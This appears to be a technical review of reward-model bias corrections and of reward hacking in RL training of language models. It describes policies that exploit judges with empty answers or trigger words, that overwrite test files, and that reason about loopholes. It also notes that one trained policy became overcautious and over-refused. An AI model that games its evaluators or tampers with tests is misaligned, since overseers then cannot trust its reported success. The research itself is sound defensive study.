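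Reward corrections can worsen evaluator manipulation. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates from damaged copies of correct solutions, but a policy in training may discover very different wrong responses. One reward model accepted only 2% of the damaged solutions and rejected 39% of the correct ones. If a policy finds a phrase that this model always accepts, and its honest attempts are correct 20% of the time, using the phrase earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.14 on average. Backward correction widens the gap from 0.86 to 1.47, which strengthens the incentive to use the phrase. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploitable false positive. Cleaner preference labels could remove such a weakness if bad labels had created it, but they would not fix a judge that accepts empty answers or a test file that the policy can edit.

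## Correcting one known bias in the reward

If developers know that a reward model overrates long answers, they can estimate how many points length adds and subtract them. This is the most direct fix for misspecification, and it can remove errors that every member of an ensemble shares, such as the preferences for long answers and lists that remained after averaging. But most reward models have several biases, and removing the reward for one can change how strongly a policy exploits the others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) shows that a correction can push a policy from one bias to another, and that the usual tests of reward models can't detect this.

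### Three ways to remove a bias

The simplest correction is a fixed penalty, such as 1 point per 100 words. To choose its size from data, developers can score a set of test responses, measure several features of each one, and fit the scores by linear regression:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\Phi\,\hat r], \qquad \hat r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

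Here Φ is the list of features, *g* contains one coefficient per feature, and φᵢ is the feature developers want to correct for. If each 100 words adds 0.5 points, the correction subtracts 1.5 points from a 300-word answer and 0.5 from a 100-word answer. Refitting the regression to the corrected scores of the same responses gives length a coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The correction therefore always passes a check on the responses used to fit it.

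The regression can remove real differences in quality along with bias. Suppose a reward model is perfectly accurate and longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality. If length is the only feature in the regression, it gets a coefficient of 0.3, and subtracting the length term penalizes good long answers. By the best-of-*n* formula, the quality of the response chosen from 64 falls from 2.34 to 2.24.

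The relationship between length and reward may also not be linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and then flattened. Suppose length adds 1 point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.5 points per 100 tokens then leaves a 100-token answer overrated by 0.5 points and a 300-token answer underrated by 0.5. Zhao and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They alternate between updating this network and training the reward model, which learns to fit human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions.

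Another approach changes the reward model's internal calculations. A reward model converts each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into a score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, average the hidden states for wordy correct answers and subtract the average for concise correct answers to the same questions. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction *p*, called a probe. They then remove that direction from every hidden state *h*:

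$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of *h* along *p*. If the final layer is linear with weights *w*, the score falls by α(*p*ᵀ*h*)(*w*ᵀ*p*). This is like the regression correction, but it uses the probe's reading instead of a word count, so it can also handle features that are hard to count, such as hedging.

Developers can also add training examples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs in which neither answer has the unwanted feature. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to add the feature, for example by filling it with jargon, and the chosen answer is left unchanged. Further training on these counterfactual pairs trains the reward model not to score answers higher for jargon.

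Too many of these pairs can train the reward model to penalize the feature, because it always appears in the losing answer. In the original training data, when only one answer had lists or similar structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time, or 655 times in 1,000 pairs. Ignoring differences in quality, adding 310 counterfactual pairs to those 1,000 would make structure's wins and losses equal. Adding 600 would reduce its share of wins to 41%, and the reward model would learn to penalize structure.

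### When the correction misses its target

Best-of-*n* and policy training compare responses to the same prompt, but developers often estimate a bias by pooling responses to many prompts. Suppose essay questions get 400-word answers that score about 6 points, and simple questions get 100-word answers that score about 3. Across all the answers, length seems to add about 1 point per 100 words. But length may have no effect on the scores of answers to the same question. Subtracting 1 point per 100 words would then remove the overall correlation but create a bias toward shorter answers to each question.

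Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), a method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. They compared it with the probe on five reward models, using each model to choose among 64 answers from Llama-3.2-1B to each held-out prompt. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general chatbot requests, and GSM8K, a set of math problems. The table shows averages over the five models, using the absolute values of the correlations.

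| Measurement | No correction | Curve subtracted | Probe removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length–reward correlation, AlpacaEval, all prompts pooled | 0.316 | 0.037 | not reported |
| Same correlation within each prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Same correlation within each prompt, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of chosen answers, GSM8K | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Subtracting the curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation but slightly strengthened the average correlation within prompts. Four of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and all five favored longer ones on GSM8K. One model's math accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

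The effects on AlpacaEval were small. In length-adjusted comparisons, answers chosen with the curve correction beat those chosen without it 48.2% to 51.2% of the time, depending on the reward model. Lamparth and Fein also developed the probe method and didn't tune the rival method for each reward model, so their comparison of the two isn't neutral. But the gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations doesn't depend on which method is better. Developers can avoid this mistake by subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and features before fitting the regression.

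### How a policy moves to another bias

A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still make another worse. Suppose a policy's answers vary in length, stated confidence and accuracy. These three traits are jointly normal, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy. The proxy reward is their sum, but the designers care only about accuracy. Longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5), because hedging takes words, and slightly more accurate (correlation 0.3). Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

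Under the optimal KL-penalized policy, the average of each feature shifts by its covariance with the proxy divided by β. With β = 1, length rises by 0.8, confidence by 0.5 and accuracy by 1.3. If developers remove length from the reward, confidence rises by 1 and accuracy by only 1. The reward for length had been encouraging hedging and useful detail, which partly offset the reward for confidence. Removing the reward for feature *i* changes the average of any other feature *j* by

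$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_j] = -\,\frac{g_i\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\phi_i,\phi_j)}{\beta}$$

The reward model's own weight on confidence doesn't change at all, so an inspection of that weight would show nothing wrong.

Correcting one bias can increase exploitation of another, even when the two are unrelated. If length, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated, variation in length acts like random noise when best-of-*n* selects for the other two. Correcting the length bias therefore raises both the accuracy and the confidence of the response chosen from 64, from 1.35 to 1.66. Training with group-relative advantages can have the same effect.

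A length penalty could favor flattery, because flattering answers from real chatbots tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each post's author to be in the wrong. After adjusting for model and prompt, responses that endorsed the author's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

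Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect in full reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general chatbot prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family, and subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. At each setting, they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps each, using the same KL penalty for all runs. The runs without a length penalty controlled for the effects of reinforcement learning itself.

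They then asked each policy 1,000 TriviaQA questions and had it state how likely its answer was to be correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers with the answer key. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to check for a general loss of ability.

| Measurement | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
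| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

With the largest penalty, the policy was wrong more often, more confident on average, and worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The length penalty caused these changes, since the control runs stayed close to the original model on trivia accuracy and confidence. The runs varied a lot, but the 95% confidence interval for accuracy, 29% to 52%, lies below the interval of 53% to 58% without a penalty. The results at 4 points were mostly too uncertain to interpret. A test of whether the policy abandoned correct answers when a user objected showed no significant change.

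Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Their explanation is plausible because reward models often penalize hedging, and a length penalty discourages it further. But stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. They didn't measure whether confident wording earned the trained policies more reward, or whether the policies refused more questions.

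The penalty may also have been too large, because Lamparth and colleagues chose its size in advance instead of estimating this reward model's length bias. Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model mildly favored length on AlpacaEval but already penalized wordy correct answers to math questions. The penalty could therefore have created a bias toward short answers while removing one toward long answers. The experiment is strong evidence that a length penalty can do unexpected harm, but weaker evidence about how it causes that harm.

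In an earlier experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, policies trained with a similar penalty still got worse late in training. They became overcautious and refused too many requests, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. So it is hard to predict which behavior a correction will encourage.

### Why a fixed test set can't reveal the outcome

Developers can find out what a correction did by comparing a policy optimized with the original reward to one optimized with the corrected reward. Ideally, the correction removes the bias, so true reward rises and no other bias changes. It may instead relocate the bias, so another bias changes and true reward doesn't improve. It can also do both, improving true reward while another bias grows. Overcorrection lowers true reward without changing other biases, and some corrections change neither true reward nor other biases.

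Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish these outcomes. The example with length, confidence and accuracy shows why. Suppose the three features are unrelated in the test responses, and the proxy is again their sum. The regression gives each feature a coefficient of 1, so the corrected reward is confidence plus accuracy. Developers then use this reward with five reference policies that differ only in how length relates to the other features. The table shows how the correction affects each optimal policy when β = 1.

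| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Removal |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Removal and relocation |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Relocation |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The test responses, their features, their true rewards and both versions of the proxy are identical in all five cases, so any score calculated from them is identical too. This includes ranking accuracy, correlation with the true reward and the remaining length bias. More test responses or more measured features don't help, because the missing information is about the policy.

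The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, rather than the table's −0.5, so confidence falls after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another bias as relocation, even a decrease. That definition seems too broad, since developers would usually welcome a decrease, but the proof works equally well with the sign reversed.

The theorem also assumes that the test responses don't come from the reference policy. If they do, developers who know β can weight each response by exp(*r̂*/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would do. The estimate is poor when optimization favors responses too rare to appear in the sample, which is where reward hacking is often worst.

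Rankings also don't reflect the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on KL-penalized training as doubling β. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, so a policy may behave differently simply because the reward has become weaker or stronger. Developers can check for a change in spread by comparing the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.

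### What measuring the policy adds

A second theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome from the average true reward and the average of each relevant feature under both optimized policies. This is true almost by definition, since those averages define the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-*n* or a short training run with at least two reference policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). If true reward falls, developers can try subtracting only part of the estimated bias. An improvement at half strength would suggest that the original correction was too large. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

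Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without relocating it. True reward fell in at least one setting for five of the methods, including two for which it fell only in the reviewers' own re-evaluation. Twelve other methods improved the policy's measured quality, but the published works didn't report enough about other biases.

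Even the recommended measurements cover only the features that developers choose. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), an audit cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that the reward model they used for GRPO rewarded made-up quotations from officials and triple spaces between words, which few developers would think to track. Averages can also hide changes. If half of the answers become overconfident and the other half too hesitant, average confidence may stay the same.

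Developers also need the true reward for the policy's new responses, or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases. And they have to decide which features are biases. Zhao and colleagues point out that people may value some extra length, for example when it provides an explanation or evidence. At most, these measurements can show that the correction didn't worsen any of the biases on a stated list.

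### Where targeted corrections worked

Zhao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a length correction can improve a policy. They used reward models with and without the correction to relabel 8,000 preference pairs, then trained policies on the new labels with direct preference optimization. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with those of the model before this training, and adjusted for GPT-4's length bias. With Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the policy's win rate from 58.6% to 62.2% and shortened the average answer from 254 to 174 tokens. With Gemma2-9B, the win rate rose from 57.4% to 59.5% and the average length fell from 267 to 189 tokens. A fixed length penalty changed the win rates by less than a percentage point in either direction.

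The policies also became slightly better at following precise instructions, so the improvement wasn't limited to GPT-4's preferences. But the correction slightly lowered the Qwen reward model's accuracy on held-out human choices, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 66% when people had preferred the shorter answer but fell from 81% to 74% when they had preferred the longer one. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have rejected a useful correction. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure confidence or sycophancy, so another bias may have grown while the policies improved.

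The probe worked well on simple biases. Reward models ranked correct answers much less accurately when those answers began with "I'm not entirely sure", and removing the uncertainty direction reduced this penalty in all five models. The length probe improved the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval for four of five reward models, to between 51.5% and 54.4%, but lowered it to 46.2% for the fifth. In the math test, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4% for one older model and changed by at most 0.2 points for the other four. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

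The best correction strength depended on the reward model. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between each model's preference for statements of low, medium or high confidence and whether it could identify the correct answer. Completely removing the confidence direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing half of the direction left the second model's correlation unchanged. That model's preference for confidence apparently contained useful information, which the full correction removed.

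When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favored agreement in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. Fein and colleagues found that using the probe to reduce this sycophancy also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. A single direction seems unable to separate sycophancy from justified agreement.

Correcting reward models with counterfactual pairs had similarly mixed effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, using 100 pairs of answers per feature and three human judgments per pair. The correction lowered the models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured answers and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophantic ones. The original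 models had favored structure about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often, so there was no excess preference to remove.

Average scores on RewardBench, an earlier version of the general test, barely changed. Training against several biases at once also improved the results for length, jargon and vagueness, so fixing one bias doesn't have to worsen another. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy with the corrected reward models, so it's unknown whether a policy would have exploited something else.

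### Effects on noise and evaluator manipulation

None of these experiments separated noise error from misspecification, so the effects on noise are mostly inferred. A correction estimated from one reward model should remove any length preference in that model, including one that arose because labelers' random errors happened to favor long answers. It wouldn't remove noise unrelated to length. If noise takes the place of confidence in the best-of-64 example, removing the length bias raises the noise error of the chosen response from 1.35 to 1.66.

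With 100 test responses and scores that vary by about 1 point for reasons unrelated to length, the estimated length coefficient is typically off by about 0.1 points per standard deviation of length. More test responses reduce this error, but what remains stays fixed during training, so a policy can exploit it.

Direct evidence shows that a correction can stop a policy from exploiting the targeted feature, as answers became shorter under both GRPO and direct preference optimization. Much less is known about tricks that developers haven't identified. The GRPO experiment suggests that a policy may switch to one of them, but it used one reward model, one starting policy and one set of prompts.

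Egashira and colleagues' experiments with planted verifier errors give a clearer example, although these weren't designed to test corrections. When the verifier had two errors, its rejection of English answers kept Qwen from exploiting the other error, a reward for the word "Certainly". Correcting only the rejection of English would have let Qwen exploit that word and then plateau. The same correction would have helped OLMo, which collapsed under both errors but only plateaued under the "Certainly" error alone.

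A policy might also learn to keep the behavior but avoid the measurement, for example by expressing unjustified confidence in wording that a probe doesn't recognize. None of these studies trained a policy against a probe long enough to find out whether this happens. Subtracting a bias from the score offers no protection if the policy can edit the tests or records that determine the score.

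## Evaluator manipulation and the defenses built for it

The fixes discussed so far address errors that exist in the reward before training begins. The harm those errors do also depends on how the policy comes to exploit them. Exploitation has three degrees. In chance exploitation, the policy finds a flaw by accident and training reinforces it. In reasoned exploitation, the policy infers what the evaluator will accept and answers to match. In tampering, the policy alters the evaluator or its inputs, for example by overwriting a file of tests.

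A high proxy reward with a low true reward is consistent with all three. The policies that collapsed onto empty answers needed only a lucky sample, so calling the collapse deliberate would be a guess. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that a symptom such as reward hacking doesn't place a case in one of the categories of Goodhart's law without evidence of the mechanism.

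### What separates chance, reasoning and tampering

Tampering is the easiest kind of manipulation to confirm, because developers can score the same response again with a protected copy of the evaluator. A response that depends on an altered test file will then fail, while one that exploits a flaw in the evaluator will still pass because the copy has the same flaw.

Reasoned exploitation is harder to establish, because it depends on what the policy knew when it answered. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for evidence of it in programming. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct against an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes and used a complete suite to compute the true reward. The training prompts contained only the problem statements. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed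 set of finished programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the replies.

The model could first judge correctness at about step 27, predict the test results at about step 47, and explain the loopholes at about step 103. Sustained hacking, in which at least a quarter of responses passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones, began only at about step 164. This knowledge, as measured by the questions, also predicted later hacking. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were hacks, the hack rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with the lowest scores and 37% for those with the highest.

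The model's reasoning about programs that used a loophole also changed. At step 40, the model treated the program as a correct solution in 82% of cases and acknowledged that the program was wrong in 11%. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. A developer who looked only at rewards would have seen the same exploit at both steps. But the model apparently believed at first that it was solving the problem, and it later recognized that a program could pass without solving it.

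Two interventions suggest that this knowledge affects what the model does. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes partway through training, the policy moved to the remaining one, which accounted for 85 to 91% of its hacks 60 steps later. Its ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole did. Removing the matching directions from the model's activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved. But it also reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the flawed tests, so the directions seem to carry general knowledge about the tests as well as knowledge about cheating.

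This is good evidence of reasoned exploitation, but a model may be able to explain how to fool an evaluator without acting on that knowledge. About a third of the loophole explanations that the model gave when questioned were missing from its own written reasoning. It may have known about those loopholes without writing them down, or the questions may have prompted reasoning it wouldn't otherwise have done. To call an exploit deliberate, researchers need evidence that the model recognized the answer was wrong, expected the evaluator to accept it, and wrote it partly because of that expectation.

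A model can tamper without such reasoning by copying examples of tampering. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that tested them. Researchers first fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of hack. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true reward only leveled off. In another experiment, a policy's early attempts at tampering failed, and it stopped trying for a while before it succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the problems.

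### Why error rates don't stay fixed

Most fixes for noise assume that the evaluator's error rates stay the same during training. Egashira and colleagues point out that this holds for random errors. For other errors, the false positive rate depends on which wrong responses the policy writes:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \sum_k w_k\, a_k$$

Here *w*ₖ is the share of wrong responses that are type *k*, and *a*ₖ is the evaluator's chance of accepting that type. Suppose an evaluator accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of answers that use an exploit, and rejects 10% of correct answers. The evaluator is the same in every row of the table.

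| Exploit's share of wrong answers | FPR | *J* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 46% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 86% | 0.04 |

A correction based on the initial rates soon becomes inaccurate, but updating the rates can be worse. If honest attempts are correct 20% of the time, backward correction with the initial rates gives the exploit an average reward 0.8 points above that of an honest attempt. With the rates from the last row, the correction divides by a *J* of 0.044, and the advantage grows to 16 points. In both cases, the exploit earns as much as a correct answer because the evaluator accepts both 90% of the time. The advantage grows because the updated correction penalizes honest mistakes far more heavily.

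Real evaluators can get less accurate as the responses change. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That comparison didn't involve training. For training to increase the errors caused by a flaw, the policy has to be able to find the flaw and exploit it repeatedly. In a training experiment with incomplete unit tests, the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

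### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training. For each flaw, they calculated its exposure, the expected number of responses per training step that use the flaw and earn a reward:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of responses per step, *p* is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the flaw, and FPR is the share of those responses that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted 40% of the time has an exposure of 4.1. One that is accepted 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses has an exposure of 0.7.

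Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems, with one of seven language-model judges as the only source of reward in each run. They studied 14 answer patterns that contain no solution but that some judges accept. These patterns initially appeared in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, and unaltered policies didn't exploit them within 300 steps. The researchers therefore added them to a short fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, where each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these amounts across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how often the judge accepted it.

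The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs. It had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only 6, and it was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.9 became established. Exploitation also began sooner when exposure was higher, with the time to onset roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

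Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. In six runs with only two patterns in the fine-tuning data, exposure correctly predicted which one the policy would exploit first and roughly when. In the other four, they simulated a patch by making the reward reject one pattern, and the prediction was right in three. Blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often didn't change which one the policy exploited first. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and then the policy exploited another.

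The policy exploited judges only on hard problems. In a group of eight responses, if the judge accepts a share *q*, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This was 1.7 to 2.0 early in training on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses, and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, where they accepted almost two thirds.

The formula also shows how a fix for noise can increase the advantage of an accepted exploit. On the hard problems, the starting policy was right about 17% of the time. If a judge accepts all the correct answers and a random 20% of the wrong ones, *q* is 0.33 and an accepted response gets an advantage of 1.3. Removing the random errors lowers *q* to 0.17 and raises the advantage to 2.1. Correct answers gain just as much as the exploit, as in the earlier examples of removing noise.

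Exposure has limits as a forecast. It predicts the first exploit, but in several runs the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. The experiments used one small policy, no KL penalty and a list of known patterns that the researchers had planted. Exposure also measures only exploits that the policy finds by chance. A policy that can reason about its evaluator might devise an exploit that appeared in none of its initial responses, and an audit of those responses would give that exploit an exposure of zero.

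### How the judge affects the speed and extent of hacking

How hard a judge is to fool might depend on its own capability or on how much more capable it is than the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared these explanations using 12 policy-judge pairs. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. Each judge saw a grade-school math problem and a proposed solution, but no answer key.

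Wang measured hacking by the fooled fraction, (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀), where FPR₀ is the FPR before training. This fraction is 0 at the start and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of test problems before training. The ranking score is the probability that the judge initially scored a correct answer above a wrong one.

| Judge | Ranking score | FPR at the start | FPR in steps 101–150 | Step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Accuracy at step 150 |
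|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 14 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 17 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 49 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 19 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 23 | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 17 | 21% |

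Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across all 12 combinations, judges with higher ranking scores tended to have a lower final fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69). Size wasn't the only factor, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up with quite different error rates.

The evidence on speed is weaker. If the gap in ability determined how quickly hacking emerged, a larger gap should have delayed it. Yet the smaller policy, which had the larger gap, reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge 2.6 times sooner than the larger policy did with the 7-billion-parameter one. A second comparison that Wang had chosen in advance pointed the same way. But with only 12 combinations and two to four runs of each, Wang couldn't statistically separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap. Only one judge was smaller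 than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker.

No combination raised average test accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. Training the larger policy with an answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even with an answer key.

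The accepted wrong answers were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, every step was right except the last sum, which gave 31 instead of 41. The policy may have learned to write more convincingly, but nothing in such an answer suggests that the policy was trying to deceive the judge. A rising acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that the policy reasoned about how to exploit the judge.

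Lyu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about judge quality. One judge, fine-tuned as a math verifier, was more accurate than the model it came from, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. The two results are compatible because a judge's score on ordinary answers predicts how it will handle ordinary mistakes, but is a poor predictor of how it will handle answers without any solution, which hardly appear in such tests. Wang also used only judges without special training and limits the conclusion to them.

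### Hardening a judge against known flaws

The most direct defense is to find inputs that fool a judge and train it to reject them. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this defense on the judge that some policies had exploited with empty answers. Over ten runs, hardening the judge this way cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few runs with many false positives had raised the original average. Eight runs across two datasets had collapsed with the original judge, but none of them did with the hardened one.

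The researchers then searched the hardened judges for new flaws and found inputs that the judges accepted 8.75 to 31% of the time. As a rough estimate from the exposure formula, a flaw that passes 31% of the time would have to appear in about 2.4% of responses in Lyu and colleagues' setup to reach the lowest exposure at which a policy exploited a flaw. That is more than 200 times as often as all 14 patterns together appeared before the researchers planted them. Hardening can therefore keep a policy from exploiting a flaw by chance for a long time without making the judge secure. It offers less protection if the policy inherits exploits from its training data or can work out new ones.

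Hardening a judge is meant to reduce false positives, but it may add false negatives. The judge could learn to reject anything unusual, including correct answers in an odd format. That is often a good trade, but developers should measure how many correct answers the judge rejects. The test also covered only one pairing of policy and judge. In another approach, researchers trained a judge to reject cut-off responses. Its acceptance rate for known tricks fell to 0.1%, but they didn't use it to train a policy.

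Developers can sometimes choose a less vulnerable judge instead. The verifier xVerify accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Developers can also protect the test environment for agents that use tools. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark in which this reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering task success.

### Alternating with an exact verifier

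If an exact verifier is available but impractical to run at every training step, developers can use it at only some steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their planted errors. When training plateaued with the flawed verifier alone, using the exact one at every tenth step was enough to make the plateau only a delay. When training collapsed with the flawed verifier alone, they had to use the exact one at every second step to prevent the collapse, and using it less often only slowed it.

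In most of these runs, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier's false positive rate still rose to 100%. Once the flawed verifier accepted every response, the policy learned only from the exact steps, so developers could have saved money by dropping the flawed verifier at that point.

Training with an exact verifier can also suppress hacking without removing the policy's knowledge of how to hack. Beigi and colleagues took a policy that was hacking its flawed tests 40% of the time and switched it to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its ability to explain the loopholes stayed almost the same. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Some of that speed may come from the general coding skill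 the policy had also gained. Among the rewards they tried, only a random one made the knowledge of the loopholes fade. A policy that behaves well under exact checking may therefore return to hacking quickly if developers later train it with a less exact evaluator.

### Auditing internal representations

A reward model's activations can contain information that its final score leaves out. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use this information to detect exploits. They train a "hacker" model to get high scores from a fixed reward model, and an "auditor" to read the reward model's activations and estimate the probability *A* that a response is genuine. The hacker is also rewarded for avoiding detection, so each model improves in response to the other.

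The auditor needs examples of exploits, and a high-scoring response from the hacker might simply be good. The method therefore ranks the hacker's responses by

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

*G* measures how far the response's score exceeds that of the answer people preferred. *C* compares the change in activations from the rejected answer to the hacker's response with the change from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and measures how closely their directions match. A response with a high *S* earns extra reward in a way that doesn't resemble what people liked.

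In the second stage, the auditor stays fixed and a new policy trains on the reward *r̂* × *A*^γ, where γ sets the strictness. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones averaged a score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an average genuine response keeps a reward of about 0.72 and an average exploit about 0.04. The formula requires nonnegative rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number raises it.

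The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The retrained reward model learned from the hacker's responses but had no auditor.

| Measurement | Before training | No defense | KL penalty | Ensemble average | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 | 184 | 157 |
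| Code that games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 40.6% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
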